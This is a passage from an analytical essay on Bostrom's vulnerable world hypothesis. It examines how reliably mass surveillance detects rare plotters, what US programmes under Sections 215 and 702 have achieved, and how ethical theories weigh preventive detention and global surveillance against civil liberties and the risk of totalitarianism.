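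### Eight missed plotters and eight million false alarms

Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could already protect itself against a considerable share of Type 1 vulnerabilities. He says this would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from activities that should stay legal. He doesn't estimate how reliable this protection would be.

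Suppose that one person in a million, Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual, is preparing an attack. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is 8,200 plotters. A system that detects 99.9 per cent of them misses about eight. With "easy nukes" this would be a success, since civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities. But if a single release of a pathogen could cause devastation, the system almost certainly fails, because the chance that at least one plotter gets through is 99.97 per cent. To lower that chance to 10 per cent, the system would have to detect about 99.9987 per cent of plotters, missing only one in 78,000.

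To stop a plotter, the tag has to work, the software has to flag the right person, the officer has to take the alarm seriously, and the police have to arrive in time. If each of these four steps succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, 33 plotters get through instead of eight.

The system will also flag some innocent people and harmless acts as dangerous. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it will flag 8.2 million of them, about 1,000 for every plotter it detects. The ratio gets worse as plotters get rarer. If there are only about 100 in the world, as the record of known attempts might suggest, the same system has a 90 per cent chance of catching them all, but it flags about 80,000 innocent people for each plotter.

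These figures describe a single check, whereas the tags would check everyone all the time. Repeated checks make plotters much easier to detect. If a plotter needs thirty days to prepare, and each day's result is independent of the others, a daily detection rate of about 21 per cent is enough to catch 99.9 per cent of plotters. But innocent people are also checked every day. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent a day would produce 3 billion false alarms a year, and about 2.5 billion people would set off at least one. Flagging only 0.1 per cent of innocent people in a whole year would require a daily false-positive rate of about one in 365,000.

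In practice, one person's results from day to day would not be independent. A chemist might set off the same alarm every working day, so false alarms would affect fewer people, but more often. The dependence is a serious problem for detection because, if the software cannot recognise what 1 per cent of the plotters are doing, it will miss the same 82 people on the thirtieth day as on the first.

A second, more careful stage can remove most of the false positives. The table shows a single check of everyone, followed by two rounds of investigation. In each round, investigators identify 99 per cent of the remaining plotters and suspect 1 per cent of the remaining innocent people.

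| Stage | Plotters still under suspicion | Plotters missed so far | Innocent people under suspicion | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 8,192 | 8 | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
| First investigation | 8,110 | 90 | 82,000 | 10 |
| Second investigation | 8,029 | 171 | 820 | 0.1 |

Two investigations reduce the number of innocent suspects ten-thousandfold, but they can't find plotters whom the automatic check missed, and they mistakenly clear another 163. The designers could make the automatic check more sensitive, but it would then flag more people and give the investigators more work. The figure of 99 per cent may also be too optimistic, because investigators who see a thousand innocent people for every plotter will come to expect the next person to be innocent.

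The harm from a false positive depends on the response. An officer's question takes a minute of the wearer's time. Bostrom also mentions that frightened governments might adopt a much harsher policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. In the table, a person who has failed only the automatic check has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter and would stay free. For those still suspected after the first investigation, the chance is 9 per cent, so the state would imprison 82,000 innocent people along with the 8,110 plotters.

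### What American surveillance programmes have achieved

No government has put a tag on every citizen, but American intelligence agencies have collected communications on a very large scale. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, has examined two of their programmes.

The first began after the attacks of September 2001 and operated from 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started with a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could look up that number's contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those in turn. If each number had 100 contacts, three steps would reach a million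 numbers.

In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the Board's chairman told Congress that the Board could not identify any case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise it mostly gave investigators more leads on people they already knew about, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with parts of the analysis, but the Board recommended ending the programme, and Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015.

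That is very little to gain from records of nearly everybody's calls, and it shows that an agency can have almost complete data about a population and still detect almost nothing new. It doesn't show that the Panopticon would fail, because a camera could record someone building a weapon, which phone records can't do. There may also have been very few undiscovered plots for the NSA to find.

In 2008 the US National Research Council considered whether terrorists could be found by searching databases for suspicious patterns of behaviour, and concluded that identifying them automatically was not feasible. Banks use similar methods successfully against card fraud, but they have a huge number of confirmed frauds to learn from, and a customer can usually resolve a mistake with a phone call. Terrorist plots are rare and differ from one another, and mistakes have much worse consequences.

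The Board also reviewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies obtain the communications of selected foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that it covers hundreds of thousands of people a year and that, by the government's account, over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The Board's 2023 review was much more favourable than its review of the telephone records. According to The Washington Times (2023), all five members agreed that the programme was valuable and had uncovered serious terrorist threats, although two refused to sign the report.

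The database includes messages between Americans and foreign targets, and officials can search it for Americans by name. Fortune (2023) quotes the Board's finding that the government had not shown these searches to have "nearly as significant value" as the programme as a whole. The Board wanted a court to review each search term that identified an American.

The FBI has since cut back on such searches, from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). These counts may be incomplete. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is strongly critical of the programme, describes press reports of an undisclosed court ruling that agencies had used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without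 logging the searches. The Board endorsed the programme again in April 2026, but it had only one member left by then, so this endorsement carries less weight than the one in 2023.

This evidence suggests that surveillance works better when agencies already have a reason to be interested in someone. That makes the Panopticon less promising, because its special purpose is to find people nobody has reason to suspect.

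Even this narrower power, Section 702, lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because a court approves it for a year at a time, and the current orders run out on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. In November senior officials asked Congress to restore the law before the new Democratic majorities took over in January. As of 18 November, Congress had still not settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

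Bostrom thinks that societies may nevertheless drift towards total surveillance as they adopt one convenience after another. The United States offers some evidence of this. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that there are 120,000 roadside cameras from a single company, Flock, and that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. But voters can reverse the drift. In the November elections, cities across the country voted to remove the cameras or to require public approval for new ones.

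### How much difference AI makes

The National Research Council reached its conclusion before today's AI systems existed. Software can now interpret speech and video that only a person could have understood in 2008, which makes the Panopticon's automatic check much more plausible. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups warned Congress in November 2026 that AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyse Americans' data on a large scale. They are probably right about the trend, but this is a claim by campaigners rather than a measurement, and it concerns the cost of analysing data rather than the accuracy of finding plotters.

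Accuracy is much harder to establish. If a test makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that a system misses no more than one plotter in 1,000, testers would therefore need to try it on about 3,000 real plotters and catch them all. To show the one in 78,000 that the single-release pathogen requires, they would need over 230,000. Perhaps a hundred people worldwide have seriously pursued such weapons in a generation. Testers could hire actors to play the plotters, but nobody would know how closely they resembled real ones. False positives are far easier to measure, because testers can run the system on large numbers of innocent people. A government could therefore have very little idea whether its system would work, even if it knew quite precisely how many innocent people would be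 flagged.

AI might also make surveillance less intrusive. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, suggests a system that looks only for threats above a certain scale and lets no human see anything else. A commenter replied that governments would soon want to use it against conventional terrorism too, and that people who felt watched would become less creative and less willing to take risks. Leong agreed that such a system would be terrifying but feared that not having it might be even worse. A narrower purpose doesn't make the system more reliable, though. The software still has to examine everybody, and the rarer the act it is looking for, the more false alarms it will raise for each real threat it finds.

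### States, insiders and countries that refuse

Even a perfect system of domestic surveillance would stop only the people a government wants to stop. In "safe first strike" the attacker is a government, and its freedom officers would not arrest their own head of state. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own populations, so a government with more control over its citizens might be more dangerous to its neighbours. But he also says better monitoring could make disarmament treaties easier to verify.

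Some of the people trusted to prevent an attack might attempt one themselves. If officers are as likely as anyone else to belong to the apocalyptic residual, a staff of four million will include about four members of it, who will know what the system looks for. Governments would also have to let some scientists work with the dangerous technology to develop defences against it. American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, although he died before any trial. Background checks and close supervision can reduce this danger, and Bostrom's design includes monitoring the officers. But that monitoring also needs staff, and somebody at the top must have the power to overrule it.

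Countries that refuse to join leave the largest gap, since even one lax country in a hundred can account for most of the successful attempts. If the countries that refuse have 1 per cent of the world's population, about 82 of the 8,200 plotters will never wear a tag. Section 702 lets the United States watch some people in other countries without those countries' agreement, provided those people use American companies' services. But being able to read a foreigner's messages doesn't give a country the power to send police to his door.

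Bostrom's answer is global governance strong enough to compel every state to take part, but his argument about lead time is a problem for this solution. If a government needs years to build the Panopticon at home, an agreement to build it everywhere could take far longer. He points out that such negotiations can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. The superpowers feared nuclear annihilation for most of the Cold War, and both acknowledged the danger, but they achieved only limited disarmament.

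## How should irreversible catastrophe be weighed against civil liberties?

Even if every country joined a surveillance system and it worked as designed, officials would have to decide what to do about people who looked dangerous but hadn't done anything. A policy of locking up anyone with a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city is a good test case, especially as Bostrom imagines officials relying on "unreliable indicators". He expects the public to support it after a few cities had been destroyed, but doesn't say whether they would be right.

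To compare the answers that different theories give, suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters, each of whom will destroy a city of a million people unless stopped. The police detain 90 of them for ten years, along with 9,000 innocent people who set off the same indicators. Each detainee has about a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

### Giving up more liberty as the danger grows

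The judge Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that people should be ready to give up more liberty as technology puts more destructive power into the hands of small groups. In *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), he proposed a rule for setting the scope of a right by weighing liberty against safety, which Macdonald's *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (2009) examines in detail. Under this rule, a right has the correct scope when expanding it slightly would reduce safety more than it increased liberty, and narrowing it slightly would reduce liberty more than it increased safety. If the danger grows, the right should shrink.

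Posner's son Eric and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule turned this into a general theory. *Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) argues that governments should be free in an emergency to use any legal instrument that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that judges should not second-guess their choices. It describes a "security-liberty frontier", a curve of policies on which neither security nor liberty can be increased without reducing the other. Posner and Vermeule think a sensible government is usually on this curve already, so after a large attack it has to give up some liberty to gain more security.

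The best argument for this view is that people already accept restrictions on liberty to prevent harm. Countries impose curfews in wartime and quarantine travellers during epidemics, and few people think these measures are always wrong. Someone who accepts a small restriction to prevent a small harm seems committed to accepting a larger one to prevent the loss of a city.

On the numbers above, the trade-off view easily justifies detention, even if a year in prison is as bad as losing a year of life. The policy saves 90 cities and imprisons 9,000 innocent people for ten years each. If the people saved live another forty years on average, the policy saves 40,000 years of life for each year that an innocent person spends in prison.

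But the same calculation justifies far more than Bostrom's policy. Detaining one person for ten years prevents as much expected harm as it causes if there is a one-in-four-million chance that he will otherwise destroy a city. Bostrom's guess for a randomly chosen person is more than one in a million, so the calculation would justify locking up everybody. A defender of trade-offs can reply that a country would collapse long before it had imprisoned its whole population, and that governments should try less harmful measures first. Both replies are fair, but they mean that comparing one prisoner with one city isn't enough. The government also has to consider how the harm of detention grows with the number of detainees, and what it could do instead.

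Bostrom suggests two milder options. The state could bar people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials needed for an attack, or require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the freedom tags. A ban on materials would do little in the "easy nukes" scenario, where the materials are glass, metal and a battery, but it might work nearly as well as detention if the weapon required a laboratory.

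### Is there always a price in liberty?

Macdonald points out that people who talk about balancing liberty and security often confuse two ideas. In a trade-off, more of one means less of the other. On a pair of scales, someone can add weight to one pan without taking any from the other. He imagines a country after an attack, with 12 units of liberty worth 12 units of welfare and 12 units of security worth only 6. The government can balance the scales by exchanging 4 units of liberty for 4 of security, so that each side is worth 8. It can also balance them by adding security without reducing liberty.

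The exchange lowers the country's total welfare from 18 to 16, though Macdonald doesn't mention this. So balancing the two sides is not worth aiming for in itself. Posner's rule avoids this mistake because it compares the gain and loss from the next small change, but his image of a pair of scales wrongly suggests that balance is the goal.

Macdonald also doubts that governments have reached the point where more security requires less liberty. About nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and inspectors left 95 per cent of them unopened. Checking more containers, or guarding nuclear material better, would have made Americans safer without taking away anyone's civil liberties.

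Macdonald's other example is a British law, passed after the attacks of September 2001, that let the government detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against it by eight to one. The judges observed that the government dealt with equally dangerous British suspects without detaining them, so detaining the foreigners could not be strictly necessary. The government could have dropped this power without reducing security. Macdonald thinks it kept the power partly because ministers feared being accused of doing too little.

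Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that none of the critics has undermined the thesis, which has always allowed that a government below the frontier can improve both liberty and security. This is correct by definition, so the disagreement is an empirical one about how often governments miss such opportunities. Macdonald's examples suggest that they miss some large ones. The container example is less clear than the British law, because inspections cost money and delay trade. Still, before a country restricts liberty to gain safety, it should consider whether it would be better to buy that safety with money.

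### Who loses, and who has to prove the gain?

The best-known criticism of the trade-off view is the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). One of his objections is that talk of balance suggests "we" all give up some liberty for more safety, when in practice most people keep their liberty and a minority loses it. A *Book Review* of Waldron's later collection on torture and terrorism illustrates the difference with airports, where every passenger gives up some privacy for a safer flight. After September 2001, by contrast, the American authorities detained many men of Arab descent without probable cause so that other people could feel safer.

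The detention example shows when this matters. Suppose that all 9,000 innocent detainees come from a minority of 100,000 people. Each member then has a 9 per cent chance of wrongful imprisonment, a thousand times the national average. If there are 100 plotters, even these people are better off under the policy, because without it they will die with everybody else. But if there is only one plotter, and the police have a 90 per cent chance of catching him, the policy adds about 0.36 years to everyone's life expectancy, while members of the minority spend an average of 0.9 years each in prison. The country as a whole still gains enormously, but the minority would be better off without the policy.

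Waldron's objection is weakest for the threats that worry Bostrom most. If a pathogen would kill nearly everyone, the people who lose their liberty to stop it also have the most to gain. The objection is much stronger when the threat is smaller or less likely, or when officials choose whom to suspect by religion or ancestry.

Waldron's other main demand is that those who propose a restriction show it will work, because a loss of liberty does not automatically produce security. Frightened people want their government to act, and may feel better when it detains suspects even if the suspects were harmless. New powers also make the state more dangerous to its citizens. The criminologist Lucia Zedner, in *Securing liberty in the face of terror* (2005), similarly calls the metaphor of balance perilous and asks what is being weighed, what tips the scales, and in whose interest.

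Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, rejects balancing for a different reason. In the social contract tradition, people accept a government to be safe from violence. On her view, personal safety is a prerequisite of liberty, so it makes no sense to weigh one against the other. She still thinks only some restrictions are acceptable. Waldron took up this challenge in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), asking whether people can enjoy any rights at all without security.

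Civil liberties seem to need some security, but not perfect security. People had rights worth having in countries with a fair amount of violent crime. If safety always came first, however small the improvement, governments could justify any restriction by pointing to some remaining danger. And a person whom the police can imprison on a 1 per cent suspicion isn't secure either. *Against A Crude Balance* (Wittes, 2016) describes the relationship between liberty and security as a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other and also threatens it.

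It also matters which liberty people give up. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron refers to Ronald Dworkin's distinction between liberty in general and particular liberties. Losing the freedom to buy a DNA synthesis machine and losing the right to a trial are both losses of liberty, but they can't be measured in a common unit.

### Precaution

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the danger. The precautionary principle is meant for cases where no one can. In its strong form, it prohibits an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

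The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that this rule against all risky actions defeats itself, because every option carries risks and the rule therefore forbids everything, including the precaution. Banning a drug, for example, may kill the patients it would have cured. In the detention example, the rule forbids leaving suspects free, because one might destroy a city, and also forbids locking them up, because that might provoke an uprising.

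He nevertheless defends a narrower rule for the worst cases. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for taking precautions against catastrophe:

1. People sometimes fail to see how large the expected loss from a very unlikely disaster is.
2. Politicians delay without good reason when voters would pay for a precaution now and benefit from it much later.
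3. Some dangers involve uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, as distinct from risk, where somebody can.

The first two reasons correct mistakes in how people apply cost-benefit analysis, and require no new theory of value. The third challenges the method itself, because nobody can calculate an expected loss without probabilities. One possible rule is then "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of freeing the suspects is a destroyed city and the worst result of detaining them is 9,000 ruined lives, maximin favours detention. Its weakness is that it ignores everything except the worst case, so a person who followed it consistently would never cross a road to see a friend, because they might be killed on the way.

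Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. A choice can be irreversible because it destroys valuable options that people could have kept open while they learned more, and a loss can be irreversible because it is unique and nothing could replace it. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses.

The value of keeping an option open depends on what waiting would reveal. A scientist can publish a useful method now, for a benefit of 100, or study it for a year first, which reduces the benefit to 95. There is a 2 per cent chance that the method is dangerous and that publishing it would cause a loss of 1,000 instead. Publishing now is worth 78 on average, and never publishing is worth nothing. If the study would reveal any danger, waiting is worth about 93, because the scientist would publish only a safe method.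 If the study would reveal nothing, waiting is worth about 73, less than publishing now.

The lost-option argument therefore supports delay when people expect to learn something, and it supports whichever choice they can undo. It is often a good argument for holding back a dangerous discovery, but a weaker one for granting powers that a government may never give up, or for detention, since nobody can give an innocent prisoner back the years he lost.

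### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues make a stronger case. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss would be impossible to recover from. For example, a bet might double a gambler's money 99 times out of 100 and take all of it the other time. Each bet nearly doubles his expected wealth, so an adviser who considers only expected wealth would tell him to keep staking everything. But after 300 bets, there is a 95 per cent chance that he has lost it all. His expected wealth is still enormous only because the average includes the 5 per cent of cases in which he wins every bet.

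Humanity has no other players whose gains could offset its ruin, so it should refuse bets that risk ruin even when each one looks good. Taleb and his colleagues apply this rule only to harm that can spread through a whole system, and they accept ordinary risk management for harm that stays local. A nuclear explosion in one city would do local harm, while a contagious pathogen could spread through the whole system. Their argument therefore gives no special support to detaining would-be bombers unless there are enough of them to bring down civilisation, but it would apply to people trying to start an unstoppable pandemic.

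The argument is a good reason not to judge repeated gambles by their average result. It is much less helpful when every option carries some risk of ruin. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has the same infinite expected loss as a one-in-two chance. People could instead choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin, but they would then have to accept any loss of liberty that reduced that chance even slightly.

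They would also need to know which option that is. The philosopher Neil Manson raised this problem in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Suppose that the mere possibility of catastrophe, however unlikely, is enough to forbid an activity. Anyone can imagine how the precaution might also lead to catastrophe, so the same principle would forbid the precaution too. Manson compared this to an objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the potential reward is infinite, and the objection is that another god might reward only unbelievers.

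In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner suggested applying maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing anything else. He would also consider only realistic outcomes. These include laboratory leaks, which have happened before, but not a god taking revenge for laboratory inspections, so the restriction answers Manson's most far-fetched cases. It doesn't settle the argument about surveillance, because tyranny is also realistic and has many precedents. Deciding which outcomes are realistic also requires at least roughly judging their probability, which the principle was supposed to avoid.

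### Rights that give way at some point

On another view, the harm to the 9,000 innocent detainees should not be weighed against other harms, because each of them has a right not to go to prison for something that other people might do. The state imprisons a burglar for a choice he made, but it imprisons these people because they resemble plotters in some way. It also treats each of them as if he could not choose to obey the law.

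A common reply is that states already confine people who have done nothing wrong, as when they quarantine carriers of a dangerous infection. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued in 1979 that preventive detention could be justified in a similar way. An important difference is that a test can detect an infection but not a future decision. A suspected bomber can also still change his mind, whereas an infected person spreads the disease whether he wants to or not. The comparison does suggest that if a state detains suspects at all, it should hold them in decent conditions, for as short a time as possible, and without calling it punishment.

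If rights are absolute, the state must release the detainees and lose the 90 cities. Few philosophers accept this. Robert Nozick, who defended very strong individual rights, left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists say it is wrong to violate a right merely because the results would be better overall, but permissible once enough is at stake. Michael Moore compares this to a dam, which holds back rising water until it spills over the top.

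This theory explains why somebody could oppose torture or internment in ordinary criminal cases and accept them to save a city. Its main difficulty is where to set the threshold. Larry Alexander has objected that if the limit is 1,000 lives, the state may not detain an innocent person to save 999 people but may do so if one more person is in danger. Any exact number looks arbitrary. The law sets somewhat arbitrary speed limits too, so this doesn't defeat the theory, but it does mean that a government can't use the theory to decide a close case.

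Uncertainty makes the difficulty worse. Officials are 99 per cent sure that each detainee is innocent, but almost certain that the policy as a whole is saving cities. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described a problem of this kind for absolute rights in 2006. A rule that permits an action whenever the chance of wronging somebody is small enough may permit each of many actions but forbid all of them together. Detention presents the reverse problem, because each decision looks indefensible by itself while the policy looks much better. A threshold deontologist has to say whether the threshold applies to the prisoner or to the policy, and that choice largely determines whether the detentions are justified.

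### Safeguards on prevention

Lawyers have tried to set limits that don't depend on finding an exact threshold. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that a state has a duty to prevent serious harm, but they worry that governments avoid providing the protections of a criminal trial by calling a measure preventive. They presume that each person is harmless, but someone may lose that presumption by committing a serious violent offence. Even then, they argue, the state should detain that person only if the danger is grave and no milder measure would work. A court should review the detention regularly, and the conditions should not be punitive.

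A 1 per cent suspicion based on unreliable indicators falls far short of this standard. Bostrom's defenders can object that Ashworth and Zedner were thinking of people who might kill one or several others, and that requiring a previous violent offence would let almost every city-destroyer go free. That objection works against the presumption of harmlessness but not against the other safeguards. Court review would release some of the 9,000 innocent people without necessarily releasing any plotters, and better detention conditions would reduce the harm to the rest. If anything, the case for safeguards is stronger when the state acts on weak evidence, because more of the detainees are innocent.

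Other kinds of prevention don't require the state to decide who is dangerous. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), Michael Rich considered technologies that make an offence practically impossible, such as sensors that stop a car from starting if the driver is drunk. These slightly inconvenience everyone, but they prevent the offence without sending anyone to prison. One objection is that people who cannot break a law no longer choose to obey it, and that societies have sometimes learned that a law was unjust because people broke it. This is a serious worry about a machine that enforces every law, but less so about one that only stops people from releasing a plague, because preserving that choice seems to have little value.

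### When the one per cent is a guess

So far we have assumed that the 1 per cent figure is correct, but it depends heavily on how many plotters there are. The example uses Bostrom's guess of one person in a million, whereas known attempts suggest a figure nearer to one in 80 million. At that rate, the country would contain only one or two plotters. The indicators would still flag the same 9,000 innocent people, so the police would detain about 8,000 of them for every plotter instead of a hundred. Officials would not see the difference, because the total number of detainees would be almost the same.

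If officials release a man and he destroys a city, everyone learns of the mistake, but if they detain a man who would never have harmed anybody, they would not find out that they were wrong. Nothing happens, and they may take this as proof that detention works.

Court rulings have occasionally made it possible to check predictions of dangerousness. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Johnnie Baxstrom, whom New York had kept in a secure hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. The state then had to move 967 similar patients, whom its psychiatrists considered dangerous, to ordinary hospitals. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza found that fewer than 3 per cent had to return to secure hospitals over the next four years. These patients were older than most violent offenders and had nothing to do with terrorism, so the exact figure doesn't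 apply to potential terrorists. But the psychiatrists had examined these patients for years, and predicting who will try to destroy a city is surely harder.

This change in the odds affects the theories very differently. On the trade-off view, detaining someone with a one-in-8,000 chance of destroying a city still saves 125 lives on average, so the policy is still easily justified despite an eightyfold error in the odds. The result reverses only if an attempt is also unlikely to succeed. If just one attempt in a thousand would succeed, as Aum's failures might suggest for difficult weapons, each detention saves an eighth of a life, or five years, which is less than the ten years the detainee loses.

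A threshold deontologist's verdict is more sensitive to the number of innocent people detained per plotter. Suppose she would permit the state to detain an innocent person only if this saves at least 1,000 others. If the state detains 100 innocent people per plotter, each of their detentions corresponds to 10,000 lives saved, and she accepts the policy. At 8,000 per plotter, the figure falls to 125, and she rejects it. For Waldron, officials who can't tell which ratio applies haven't shown that there is a gain worth the loss. Maximin still supports the policy, because it ignores probabilities and the worst case is just as bad as before.

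None of these responses to uncertainty is obviously right. Demanding proof protects innocent people, but with a new pathogen the proof might not come until people have died. Acting on the worst case gives officials no reason to improve their estimates. A reasonable compromise is to match the severity of the measure to the quality of the evidence. Weak evidence can justify a background check or a temporary ban on buying certain equipment, because officials can easily correct a mistake, but ten years in prison requires much better evidence.

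### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind gives an example of the opposite approach in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind, who relied heavily on interviews with officials, presents this as a guiding idea of the administration's later policy, including the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

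The doctrine is right that a government that waits for proof of a nuclear plot may wait too long, and that it can be right to act on a danger that probably isn't real. But treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty makes the danger count a hundred times as much as it should. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and a war to prevent it would kill 20,000. At a 1 per cent chance, the attack represents 1,000 expected deaths, so the war would kill twenty times as many people as it could be expected to save. If the government treats the attack as certain, the war appears to save five people for every person it kills. If the attack would instead kill a billion people, a 1 per cent chance represents ten million expected deaths, which can justify a drastic response without anyone treating the attack as certain.

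After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The Iraq Body Count project has recorded more than 180,000 violent civilian deaths in the war and the years of conflict that followed. The doctrine was not solely to blame. American intelligence agencies had stated with high confidence in October 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, so many supporters of the war believed the probability was far above 1 per cent. Their main mistake was to trust a bad estimate. The doctrine would have made that mistake harder to catch, because if a 1 per cent probability is enough for war, there is little reason to find out whether the true figure is 1 or 90 per cent.

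Sunstein objected in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) that anyone who applied a 1 per cent rule to every course of action would be unable to do anything. The intelligence on Iraq is an example. In October 2002 the CIA director, George Tenet, sent the Senate a declassified exchange from a closed hearing, in which an intelligence official had said that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. The official rated the chance that Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons as "pretty high" if the United States attacked and he believed he was finished. Both probabilities were above 1 per cent, so the rule required the president to treat an Iraqi attack as certain whether or not he invaded.

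## Could the means of prevention become a catastrophe themselves?

The invasion of Iraq was a costly precaution, but American voters could turn against the party that ordered it, and eventually did. People living under a worldwide system of surveillance and enforcement might have no such remedy. If a dictator or a fanatical movement captured the system and used it to crush all resistance, humanity could permanently lose most of its potential even if no city were destroyed. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) cites Toby Ord, who counts such an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential risk.

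The usual reason for demanding near-total prevention is that even one catastrophe, such as the release of a doomsday pathogen, could be irreversible. The same concern applies to preventive measures that could lead to a world tyranny.

Extinction is certain to last, whereas a tyranny lasts only if it keeps defeating its opponents. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand, it would need to cut that risk to 0.07 per cent a year. So tyrants face cumulative risk too, and need near-total prevention of threats to their rule. But a system that could find nearly every would-be mass murderer could probably also find nearly every conspirator.

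### What ended earlier tyrannies

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian world order could be stable. In extracts published earlier on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last long. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before losing a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan argues that totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if such regimes are bound to be short-lived, but that it is one of the most important if they were just unlucky and a future tyrant could learn from their mistakes.

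Of the three regimes, only the Nazis were brought down by foreign armies. The Soviet Union and China changed because later leaders didn't want to rule as Stalin and Mao had. Caplan therefore thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends on finding successors who still believe in it. It could protect their faith by cutting them off from the outside world, but a country that does this falls dangerously far behind its rivals. So as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign influences that may demoralise them. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

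A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies or rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without putting itself at a competitive disadvantage. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by its policies could not escape by moving abroad. Defenders of global governance can reply with Bostrom's point that the institution would only need to make states cooperate on the gravest dangers. But an institution that could force every country to install cameras could probably force it to do other things too. Bostrom also says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, but nothing in that arrangement would keep the superpower from becoming totalitarian.

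Three regimes are a small sample, and North Korea fits Caplan's argument less well. It has lasted longer than the Soviet Union did, and power has twice passed from father to son. It has survived by accepting isolation and poverty while South Korea grew rich. That supports Caplan's claim that isolation is expensive, but it also shows that a regime can stay isolated and poor for generations, even with a rival next door.

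Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admits this involves guesswork. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes the estimate along with a warning that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for world government. He thinks unification itself may be a greater threat than the dangers it is supposed to address.

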